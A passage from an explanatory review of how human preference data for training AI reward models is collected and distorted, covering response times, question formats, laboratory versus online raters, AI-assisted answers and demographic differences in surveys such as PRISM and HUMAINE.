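*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. If a rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the reward model learns to put a larger gap between the scores in the quicker pair. It doesn't matter if another rater takes twice as long over every pair. In simulations where raters differed in speed, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

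They then tried it on real judgements of text by 227 crowd workers, in a dataset called MultiPref, and response times did not help. The workers had also filled in questions about the strength of their preference, the qualities of the replies and their reasons, which probably blurred the timing. Other signals in the same dataset did better on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models with new material:

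| Signal of strength | Gain over choices alone |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four raters of the same pair | 3.0 points |
| Rater's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points, not statistically significant |

Measuring agreement is expensive because four people must judge each pair. Agreement is also a poor guide to the strength of a preference when groups differ. In the diagnosis example, raters would split 60 to 40, and the method would treat the pair as a weak preference even though four in ten raters feel strongly.

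### Averaging over people who differ

Sawarni and colleagues assume that all raters share one set of preferences. Without that assumption, the ratio of mean choice to mean time can even have the wrong sign, because it is not the same as the average of each person's preference strength. This happens with the divided users described earlier, who have drifts of +1 and −3 and a boundary of 1. Those who mildly prefer A sometimes choose the other option by mistake, so only about 53% of all users choose A. The mean choice is 0.06 and the mean time is 0.59, which gives a ratio of +0.10 in favour of A, while the true average strength is −0.6.

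Echenique and colleagues solved this problem in May 2026. They weight each choice by a function of how long it took and average the weighted choices. With the boundary at 1, a choice made in 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one made in 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one made in 2 units has a weight of 0.004. They prove that this average equals the population's average strength of preference, whatever the mix of people, and that no other smooth weighting does this. For the divided users, the average would be −0.6. The developer does not need to ask anyone twice or know who they are.

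The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. The developer does not need to know this boundary in advance and can estimate it from the fastest responses, because a high boundary makes very quick choices rare whatever the person prefers. If some people are more cautious than others, the guarantee no longer holds.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and ten dollars up to a year later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover that average from anonymous choices. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences point in the same direction, reached 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993–0.994 without them. The gain is consistent with the theory, but choices alone already came close to the average, and choosing between two sums of money takes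 far less reading than choosing between two long replies.

### Distraction and careless clicks

Response times recorded online include much more than deciding, because people read at different speeds, answer the door or look at another tab. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method is not very sensitive to small errors in the reading time it assumes, but actual reading time varies with the text. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref comparisons by length and still found no benefit from using response times.

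With the weights used by Echenique and colleagues, careless clicks can distort the average more than interruptions do. An interruption makes a choice look slow, so that choice gets almost no weight. If interruptions are equally common on both sides, the average shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. With the boundary at 1, a careless click after 0.1 units of time, about a sixth of the average response time in the divided population, has a weight of 9. If just over 6% of users clicked on A that quickly without reading, the average would rise from −0.6 to above zero. Showing the replies in random order would make careless clicks cancel out on average, provided that people click by position, but they would still add a lot of noise. A developer would also have to discard implausibly fast responses before estimating the boundary, because the estimate depends on the fastest responses.

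### When the format changes the answer

A more direct way to measure the strength of a preference is to have people score each reply. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether scores and comparisons lead to the same preferences. Thirteen MTurk workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined the judgements of three workers for each of 500 pairs. In about 60% of the pairs, the ratings and the comparison implied different preferences.

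Most of that disagreement comes from ties, so it is less serious than it sounds. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. That is still a lot, since it is about a third of the 41.5% of pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

Different people used each format, and people disagree even when the format stays the same. In pairwise comparisons, a fourth worker matched the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half a match counted when only one side called a tie. The 60% therefore reflects differences between people and ordinary inconsistency as well as the effect of the format.

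*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise for choices between gambles. If one question format is noisier than another, the results can differ even when people's preferences stay the same. This could explain why people seem more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each, a long-observed pattern that led many economists to conclude that people have no stable preferences. Of 323 earlier experiments, about 80% were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

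This doesn't fully rule out an effect of format. Newer data, in which the same people both chose and set prices, allowed a sharper test. Assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Preferences shifted towards caution about as often as away from it. For AI feedback, this suggests having the same people both rate and compare at least some of the replies.

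The feedback format can also distort the evaluation of a finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11 points and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were almost equal, at 4 and 5 points. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing could therefore overestimate the improvement.

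### What people ask for in their own words

Open questions let people say what they care about, even if neither reply on the screen offers it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 statements from the PRISM dataset in which people described, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should behave.

About half of the participants (49%) asked for truthfulness, while 23% asked for the next most common value, a helpful and friendly manner. But people meant different things by "truth". Some wanted the consensus of experts with sources, others wanted every side of an argument so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted facts that they thought political correctness was hiding. All of them would tick a box marked "truthful", but an answer that satisfies one group may annoy another.

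Participants disagreed about other wishes. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on content, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them.

Many people also wanted one behaviour by default and another if the user requested it, for example that the system should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A choice between two replies to one prompt cannot express such a rule. A reward model could learn it from many comparisons if only some of the prompts contained the request, but the developer would first have to know that the condition mattered, and open statements are a good way to find that out.

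The statements are less useful for counting how many people hold a view. The typical respondent spent 13 minutes on the survey of about 20 questions, and the statements average 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who did not mention privacy may still want it. Two people also sorted the same statements into categories, and their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

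People may also choose something different from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations in PRISM and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with people wanting the truth and often being unable to tell which reply has it. If so, a developer would be wrong to conclude from these choices that users do not care about accuracy.

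### Reasons invented afterwards

People may not know why they made a choice, so the reasons they give afterward may be unreliable, even though asking for them seems to combine the advantages of comparisons and open text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI replies and then justified the choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice in 91% of the 200 cases.

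One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page swapped in the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications of swapped replies were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer could not use length or writing time to filter them out.

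The swap was hard to catch because the second page showed only one reply, without a label, and the texts were unfamiliar and of no personal importance to participants. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they had not reported the swap, and 40% showed some awareness of it at some point. The result shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice, especially if the person writes it afterwards with only one reply in view. It doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice, which would at least prevent them from fitting the criteria to the outcome.

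### Cost and privacy

Some richer records take much more time to collect than others. Logging response times takes almost no extra effort. Participants who stated amounts for Whitfill and Slocum reported that each item took 6–10% longer. For a collection the size of Anthropic's, that would add 150 to 250 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to explain every choice aloud. It is therefore practical to measure strength of preference for the whole collection, but to gather reasons for only a small part of it.

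The privacy risks follow a different order. Repeated choices are cheap to collect, but the developer has to link them to a person. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes recording how people read the replies, and its gaze estimates show, for instance, a rater lingering on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. Such a record could explain a choice without asking the rater for a reason, but it requires monitoring them closely. Open text can expose even more. One PRISM respondent, explaining why they disliked refusals, described their own suicidal thoughts. Removing the name may not make such a statement anonymous.

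## Controlled comparisons of laboratory and online participants

A laboratory also gives researchers control over how people work. Participants put their phones away, and a researcher can answer questions about the task. To find out whether this control is worthwhile, researchers have to compare people doing the same kind of task in a laboratory and online. Two studies did this, one with games played for money and one with choices between gambles. Neither involved AI answers, but both included options that were plainly mistakes to choose, which makes inattention much easier to detect.

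### Four games on equal budgets

In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) spent about $1,650 on each of three groups: 74 undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, at about $22 each; 385 people on Prolific (a website for recruiting research participants), at about $4.40 each; and 548 workers on MTurk, at about $3 each.

Every participant played four games with an anonymous partner and chose in each whether to cooperate or defect, which appeared on screen as options A and B. The table shows what a player earned.

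| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-temptation dilemma | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
| Low-temptation dilemma | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
| Easy game 1 | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| Easy game 2 | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

The easy games measure attention because, whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates earns more and raises the total for both. Both selfish people and people who care about the total should therefore cooperate. Defecting in easy game 1 costs both players money. In easy game 2, it costs the player $5 and gives the partner only $1 more, so hardly anyone who understood the payoffs would choose it. All participants had passed a comprehension test, but 11% of the students, 12% of the Prolific participants and 37% of the MTurk workers defected in at least one easy game.

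These figures understate inattention, because someone choosing at random gets both easy games right a quarter of the time. In the laboratory, 10.8% made a mistake, which implies that 14.4% were choosing at random (10.8% divided by 0.75). Some people might also pick whichever option comes first, so Gupta and colleagues reversed the order for about a third of each group. With the wrong option first, the share of MTurk workers who made a mistake rose by 16 percentage points, while the other two groups showed no clear change. Taking both habits into account, the researchers estimated that 14% of the students, 19% of the Prolific participants and 60% of the MTurk workers paid no attention to the payoffs.

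### Why the cheap data should have won

If a share γ of participants choose at random, any difference in behaviour between two games shrinks to 1−γ of its true size. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people, so *n* participants are worth roughly

$$n\,(1-\gamma)^2$$

attentive ones. By this rule, the 74 students were worth about 54 attentive people, the 548 MTurk workers about 90 and the 385 Prolific participants about 250. The calculation resembles the effective sample size, except that it allows for inattention instead of self-selection. Even a group that mostly ignored the payoffs should have been better value than the laboratory.

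Gupta and colleagues calculated each group's chance of revealing an effect of the size found in earlier laboratory experiments, assuming the groups differed only in attention. The chance was 75% for the laboratory, 88% for MTurk and 99.7% for Prolific. A 90% chance would have required spending $2,940 in the laboratory, $1,830 on MTurk and $660 on Prolific.

### Why the laboratory won anyway

The effect was a rise in cooperation from the high-temptation to the low-temptation dilemma. A purely selfish player defects in both, but people who also care about their partner cooperate more when there is more to gain from cooperating and betrayal makes less difference to the payoffs. The Rapoport ratio captures this by dividing the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection by the difference between the payoffs for betraying and being betrayed. It is 13/26, or 0.50,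 in the high-temptation dilemma and 10/14, or 0.71, in the low-temptation dilemma. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected cooperation to rise by about 14 percentage points.

The students behaved much as expected, but cooperation rose only from 56.6% to 57.7% on Prolific and fell slightly on MTurk. The laboratory therefore came closer to the expected result on the main comparison, with a fifth as many participants as Prolific.

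Only a few students account for this result. The number of people who made no mistake in the easy games and cooperated in only one of the two dilemmas can be calculated from the published shares.

| Group | Cooperated only under low temptation, as predicted | Cooperated only under high temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (74) | 14 (19%) | 7 (9%) |
| Prolific (385) | 41 (11%) | 37 (10%) |
| MTurk (548) | 51 (9%) | 45 (8%) |

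The laboratory's lead in this table is seven students, and a different group of 74 students might easily have shown a weaker effect. The main reason to trust the result is that it agrees with earlier laboratory work.

It is also unclear why the students responded more to temptation. Inattention cannot explain the difference between them and the Prolific participants, who made hardly more mistakes. Prolific participants were more cooperative in general, with 42% cooperating in all four games compared with 28% of the students. They may care more about their partners. If so, their weak response to temptation is a real preference, and a developer who relied on the students would overestimate how much money sways people.

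Students also played for higher stakes. Every student received the payoff from one of the four games, but online participants had only a 10% chance of receiving one. Betraying a cooperative partner under high temptation brought an extra $7 in that game, which was worth $1.75 on average to a student and less than 18 cents to an online participant. Gupta and colleagues set the stakes this way to match the usual pay on each platform. Because the people, place and pay all differed, their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the laboratory itself.

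In a follow-up, the researchers gave another 125 people on Prolific two harsher dilemmas. In the harshest, cooperating together paid $14 and defecting together $13, while betraying a cooperative partner paid $25. Only 32% cooperated, compared with 58% in the low-temptation dilemma. This 26-point drop was about half the 48 points that earlier laboratory data predicted, but it was large enough that Prolific's low price made it less expensive than the laboratory for detecting the effect. The researchers calculated that a 95% chance of detection would cost $379 on Prolific and $484 in the laboratory. The laboratory figure is a projection, since no students played the harsher games.

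If the same holds for AI feedback, a developer can cheaply establish online which of two replies people prefer when the difference is large. A laboratory study may be better value for subtle differences, but only if its participants are sensitive to the same things as the target population.

### Training the same networks on both kinds of data

Gupta and colleagues compared the laboratory and online data directly. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model learns from each source. It used two existing collections of choices between gambles, CPC15 from the laboratory and choices13k from MTurk.

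| | CPC15 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 446 students at two Israeli universities | 14,711 MTurk workers in the United States |
| Different problems | 150 | Over 13,000 |
| Choices per person | 750 | 200 |
| Pay | A fee plus the result of one choice, about 45 shekels on average | $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one choice |

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected the online dataset in a format close to the one used in the laboratory. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used most of that dataset to develop a theory of choice that predicted the online decisions better than existing theories did.

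They tested the theory on problems they had left out of training. This shows whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal a distortion throughout the dataset. Transfer testing can reveal one because the researcher trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another. If people behave alike in both, the model should predict both about equally well.

The networks in this study predict the share of choices that go to one of the two gambles. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, multiplied by 100, so an error of 1 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

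| Training data | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.53 (about 7 points) | 2.77 (about 17 points) |
| Online | 1.94 (about 14 points) | 1.30 (about 11 points) |

Both networks had larger errors on problems from the setting they were not trained on. The laboratory-trained network's error was about five times as large there, and the online-trained network's error rose by half.

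The online shares are harder to predict because each is based on only 16 people on average, compared with around a hundred in the laboratory, so chance affects them more. But this extra noise affects both networks equally when they are tested on the same problems, and on each set the network trained on data from that setting was clearly more accurate.

The two networks were also trained differently. Since 150 problems are too few to train such a network from scratch, Thomas and colleagues followed a method of Bourgin and colleagues and first trained the laboratory network on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory. In the original work, this pretraining reduced the error of networks trained on the laboratory data from 7.39 to 0.53, but it made almost no difference with the full online set. When Thomas and colleagues pretrained an online-trained network in the same way, its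 error was 1.00 on online problems and 1.38 on laboratory problems. Its error on laboratory problems was still more than twice the laboratory-trained network's 0.53, so pretraining does not explain the gap.

### Guessing and noise

Few problems appear in both collections, so Thomas and colleagues had both networks predict choices for the same gambles and compared the predictions. They differed most when one gamble was clearly better. The extreme case is stochastic dominance, in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to reach any given amount and more likely to reach some amounts. For example, a 90% chance of $20 dominates an 80% chance of $20, whatever a person's attitude to risk. In 95% of the laboratory problems with a dominant gamble, participants chose it between 84% and 100% of the time. The corresponding online range was 62% to 97%.

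The researchers suspected that some MTurk workers were guessing and that the rest were choosing less consistently than the students. To test this, they took the laboratory-trained network's predicted share *p* and converted it into an online prediction:

$$p_{\text{online}} = 0.276 \times 0.5 + 0.724 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.62\,\ell}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this model, 27.6% of online participants guess, so their choices split evenly between the two options. For the rest, the log-odds of choosing a gamble are 62% of their laboratory value. The model predicts that a gamble chosen by 95% of students in the laboratory would be chosen by 76% of online participants, and that one chosen by 60% of students would be chosen by 55% online.

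This adjustment reduced the laboratory-trained network's error on new online problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the online-trained network. But it raised the error on laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43. The added noise therefore matched something specific to the online data rather than improving the network generally.

Two simple kinds of noise can reproduce most of the difference, but the fit does not prove that 27.6% of the workers were guessing. Thomas and colleagues chose both numbers to match the online choices, and the datasets they used contain only group averages, so they could not identify individual guessers. The American workers may also gamble differently from the Israeli students, and they had lower pay and fewer chances to learn from repeated play.

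Students in a laboratory are not always a reliable standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, and a test of attention on which MTurk workers did better than laboratory participants. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that Prolific and CloudResearch, a similar platform, produced better data than an undergraduate participant pool.

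### What noise does to learned values

A reward model trained on noisy choices underestimates how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply that 95% of people prefer gets a reward 2.9 points higher than the alternative. If the noise found in choices13k lowers that share to 76%, the difference falls to 1.2 points.

Guessing also limits how strong a preference can appear. If 27.6% of raters guess and all the others prefer the same reply, that reply still gets only 86% of the votes, a lead of 1.8 points. The same limit applies even when the other reply recommends a lethal dose and everyone who reads it rejects it.

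When noise is equal for all pairs of replies, the better reply still scores higher, and the developer can partly compensate for the noise by reducing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But raters' attention probably varies with the material. If they read short jokes carefully and skim long medical answers, the reward model will learn clear preferences about humour and only weak ones about medicine.

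A flexible model can't distinguish such indifference from real indifference. For dominated gambles, Peterson and colleagues' theory assigns a fixed probability, learned from the online data, to people choosing the worse gamble. Thomas and colleagues argue that this behaviour may not be general, because laboratory participants chose the worse gamble less often. The theory therefore reflected the online setting as well as human choice, and a reward model could likewise reflect the setting in which its feedback was collected.

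### Do gambles resemble judgements of AI answers?

One objection is that choosing a gamble has little in common with judging an AI answer. A gamble is described by a few numbers and has real money at stake, whereas people comparing two AI replies have to read several paragraphs, usually for a fee that does not depend on their choice. Careful people may also disagree about which reply is better.

The objection applies strongly to the finding that students responded more to incentives, which Gupta and colleagues say may be specific to games of cooperation. It also applies to the exact levels of noise. Developers who hire specialists may get more attentive raters than these studies found on MTurk. But raters have more reason to skim long replies, so inattention could also be worse.

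The effect of guessing does carry over to ratings of AI replies, because random picks pull any share towards 50%, whatever the two options are. The method of using easy games also carries over. A developer could add pairs in which one reply is a copy of the other with a few sentences scrambled, vary which comes first, and use the mistakes to estimate how many raters are not reading. This would measure the noise in the developer's own pool without relying on a figure from gambling experiments.

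### Answers written by AI tools

Raters can now also ask a chatbot to answer for them. This may do more damage than guessing, because a chatbot's consistent biases do not average out to an even split.

How often participants use AI to answer depends greatly on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. The study flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. That was 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. The method could be wrong about individuals, but the flagged participants did answer differently when asked whom they would like to have dinner with: 16 of 46 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared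 with one of the other 153.

Flagged participants also differed on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they said they were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a chatbot had picked these options or the participants had clicked carelessly. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk workers, they suspected AI use in fewer cases (at least 27.5%), but 29% of the responses were useless, including "traffic jam" as an answer to a question about data.

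The best evidence on how often Prolific participants use AI to complete studies comes from their chatbot histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT records of 408 volunteers to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the volunteers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, only 1% of all submissions involved its use, and this share did not rise detectably over time. The 1% figure could be too low for Prolific as a whole because the records do not cover other chatbots, or too high because all the volunteers used ChatGPT at least weekly.

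Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, with more than 200 each. If one of them joined an AI feedback project in which a few raters supply most of the judgements, the share of AI-made labels could be far above 1%. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's check for AI-written text does not cover. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions. This included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

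Self-reports are broadly consistent with these records. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a pilot survey of German Prolific participants, 6% said they used AI to write answers or pick options, and 73% said they did not use it at all. Reported use is higher in crowd work that involves a lot of writing, where it approaches one third, according to Lin (2026) in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

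Researchers disagree more about how common it is for AI agents to complete a whole survey without a person. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to catch agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate of no more than 1% on most platforms, from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap could come from people failing the tests because they may pay less attention at home than with a researcher in the room.

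Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in a low figure. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result against known agents, but it does not show how well the detector would catch an agent built to evade it.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and also found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting widely for a short first study, then inviting only the people who answer well to take part in the main study. This should reduce measurement error, but it could add selection error if careful respondents want different things from an AI system than hurried ones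 do.

### Raters under strain

Even attentive raters who answer without AI may judge differently after a hard week. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress changes which replies raters reward. They suggest that people who spend their days reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement over those that move on to practical help.

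Guessing moves measured preferences towards an even split, whereas a state of mind shared by many raters would shift them in one direction. If strained raters make a share *f* of the judgements, and strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall share choosing it rises by *f* × δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, *f* is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting reply. The reward model then scores that reply 0.12 points higher than the other.

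Preference fine-tuning can magnify this small lead. In theory, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds more than triple. As with selection error, hiring more raters under the same conditions would not help.

All these numbers are hypothetical. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from websites, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference ratings. They propose an audit that would use 200 prompts to check whether public models are especially quick to validate the user's feelings when the prompt involves grief or loneliness. A developer could also produce this pattern by deliberately training its model to be warm, so the audit can't show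 that strained raters caused it.

Their most direct prediction is that raters will prefer validating replies more strongly as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing this requires either records that only AI developers and their contractors hold or an experiment that exposes some raters to such material, which would need ethical review. A simpler check would be to ask rested volunteers in a laboratory to judge pairs of replies that a contractor's raters had already judged. If the volunteers chose the validating reply less often, strain would be only one possible cause of the difference.

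## What broad surveys show about differences between people

Two groups of raters can also disagree because they want different things from an AI system. Early feedback projects could hardly measure these differences because they asked few people and recorded little about them. Since 2023, three teams have recruited much more widely and kept track of who gave each judgement.

### How the three projects found people

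For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. They chose 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas to stop the regions with the most Prolific workers from dominating. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

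Each participant first described their background, their use of AI, their personal values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The study collected 68,371 ratings, each linked to the participant's profile.

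PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. Outside the UK and the US, there were about 25 participants per country of residence on average. Israelis make up 94% of the Middle Eastern group, 99% of the text is in English, and the participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated. A later project, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), took its preference pairs from only seven of PRISM's countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel.

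*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in just two countries, the UK and the US, judged 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. They set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower criteria such as communication style.

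The 119,890 judgements in HUMAINE come from about 24,000 comparisons, roughly one per participant, so a few people cannot dominate the results as a few did in Anthropic's dataset. But the quotas did not cover gender, education or income, and all participants had signed up to do paid online studies.

The third project, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Meta and involved two separate groups of people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults for a survey, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each respondent saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four prepared replies to each.

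The published dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 other people, hired by a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's written explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree.

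These annotators were much less representative than the survey respondents. Zhang and colleagues had asked the company to match the population of AI users in each country, but people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English and the staff checking the annotators' written explanations had to be able to read them. Only about 7% of the French annotators had a secondary education or less. After a second round of recruitment, the team could select 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance them by education.

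### What changes when different people choose

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM for three case studies. In the first, they sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether a person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted the topic. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of these relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than people born in any other region.

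Many questions still came from a mix of people. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked, in almost the same words, whether God exists. Even people who asked the same question and received the same reply rated it differently, so differences in topic cannot explain all the disagreement.

The second case study ranked the 21 models separately for each region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These shifts partly reflect chance, because even random groups of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. The subject of the conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, for example, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything.

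The third case study most closely resembles a decision a developer would make. Kirk and colleagues drew a group of participants at random, used the group's average ratings to choose one model, and calculated how well that model would suit everybody in the national sample. They repeated this many times for groups of different sizes and kinds.

Groups of 10 chose a poor model more often than groups of 100, as expected from sampling error. In the US, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by groups of 100 people of both sexes. More surprisingly, groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White groups, even though their choices left non-White people worse off.

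Better sampling also has a limit, because people disagree about which model is best. The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three others. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Some researchers have therefore used PRISM to train models for individual users, as in *PRISM-X* (2026).

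### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues added a term for the rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. They gave each model an overall skill, θ, and a set of adjustments for age, ethnic and political groups. For a particular participant, the lead of model A over model B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{3}}$$

where *u* is the sum of a model's adjustments for the three groups the participant belongs to. The formula also allows for ties, whose frequency depends on a number ν:

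$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

Suppose two models, A and B, have the same overall skill, but η is 0.2 for younger people and −0.2 for an equal number of older people. With ν at 0.22, about 10% of comparisons end in a tie. Younger people prefer A by 54% to 36%, and older people prefer B by the same margin. Pooling their votes would make the models look equally good. To produce an overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population.

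Age made the largest difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, first overall, also came first with the oldest group in both countries.

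Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many models in the lower part of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in votes could move one of them several places. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so a model's win rate within one group has a standard error of about four percentage points. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected age, ethnicity and politics about equally and is unlikely to explain why age stands out.

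Differences in topic more plausibly explain part of the age effect. Participants chose what to talk about, and PRISM suggests that older and younger people choose differently, so they may have preferred different models because they asked for different things. A developer would have to give both groups the same prompts to find out whether they would want different answers to the same question.

Even 23,404 people are too few to measure some combinations of groups reliably. The UK data included only 26 observations from Black supporters of the Reform UK party. If about 10% of comparisons end in a tie, a tie rate based on 26 comparisons has a standard error of about six percentage points. Tie rates for some combinations of ethnicity and politics in the UK differed from the expected rate by up to 8.5 points, but in a group this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

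Ratings also depend on whether the conversations give people something to judge. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of overall verdicts, but in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Most conversations were requests for information, and many probably gave the two models no occasion to behave differently on these points. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of how often they declare ties, but it wouldn't show what they want from a model in a difficult case.

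### Variation within countries

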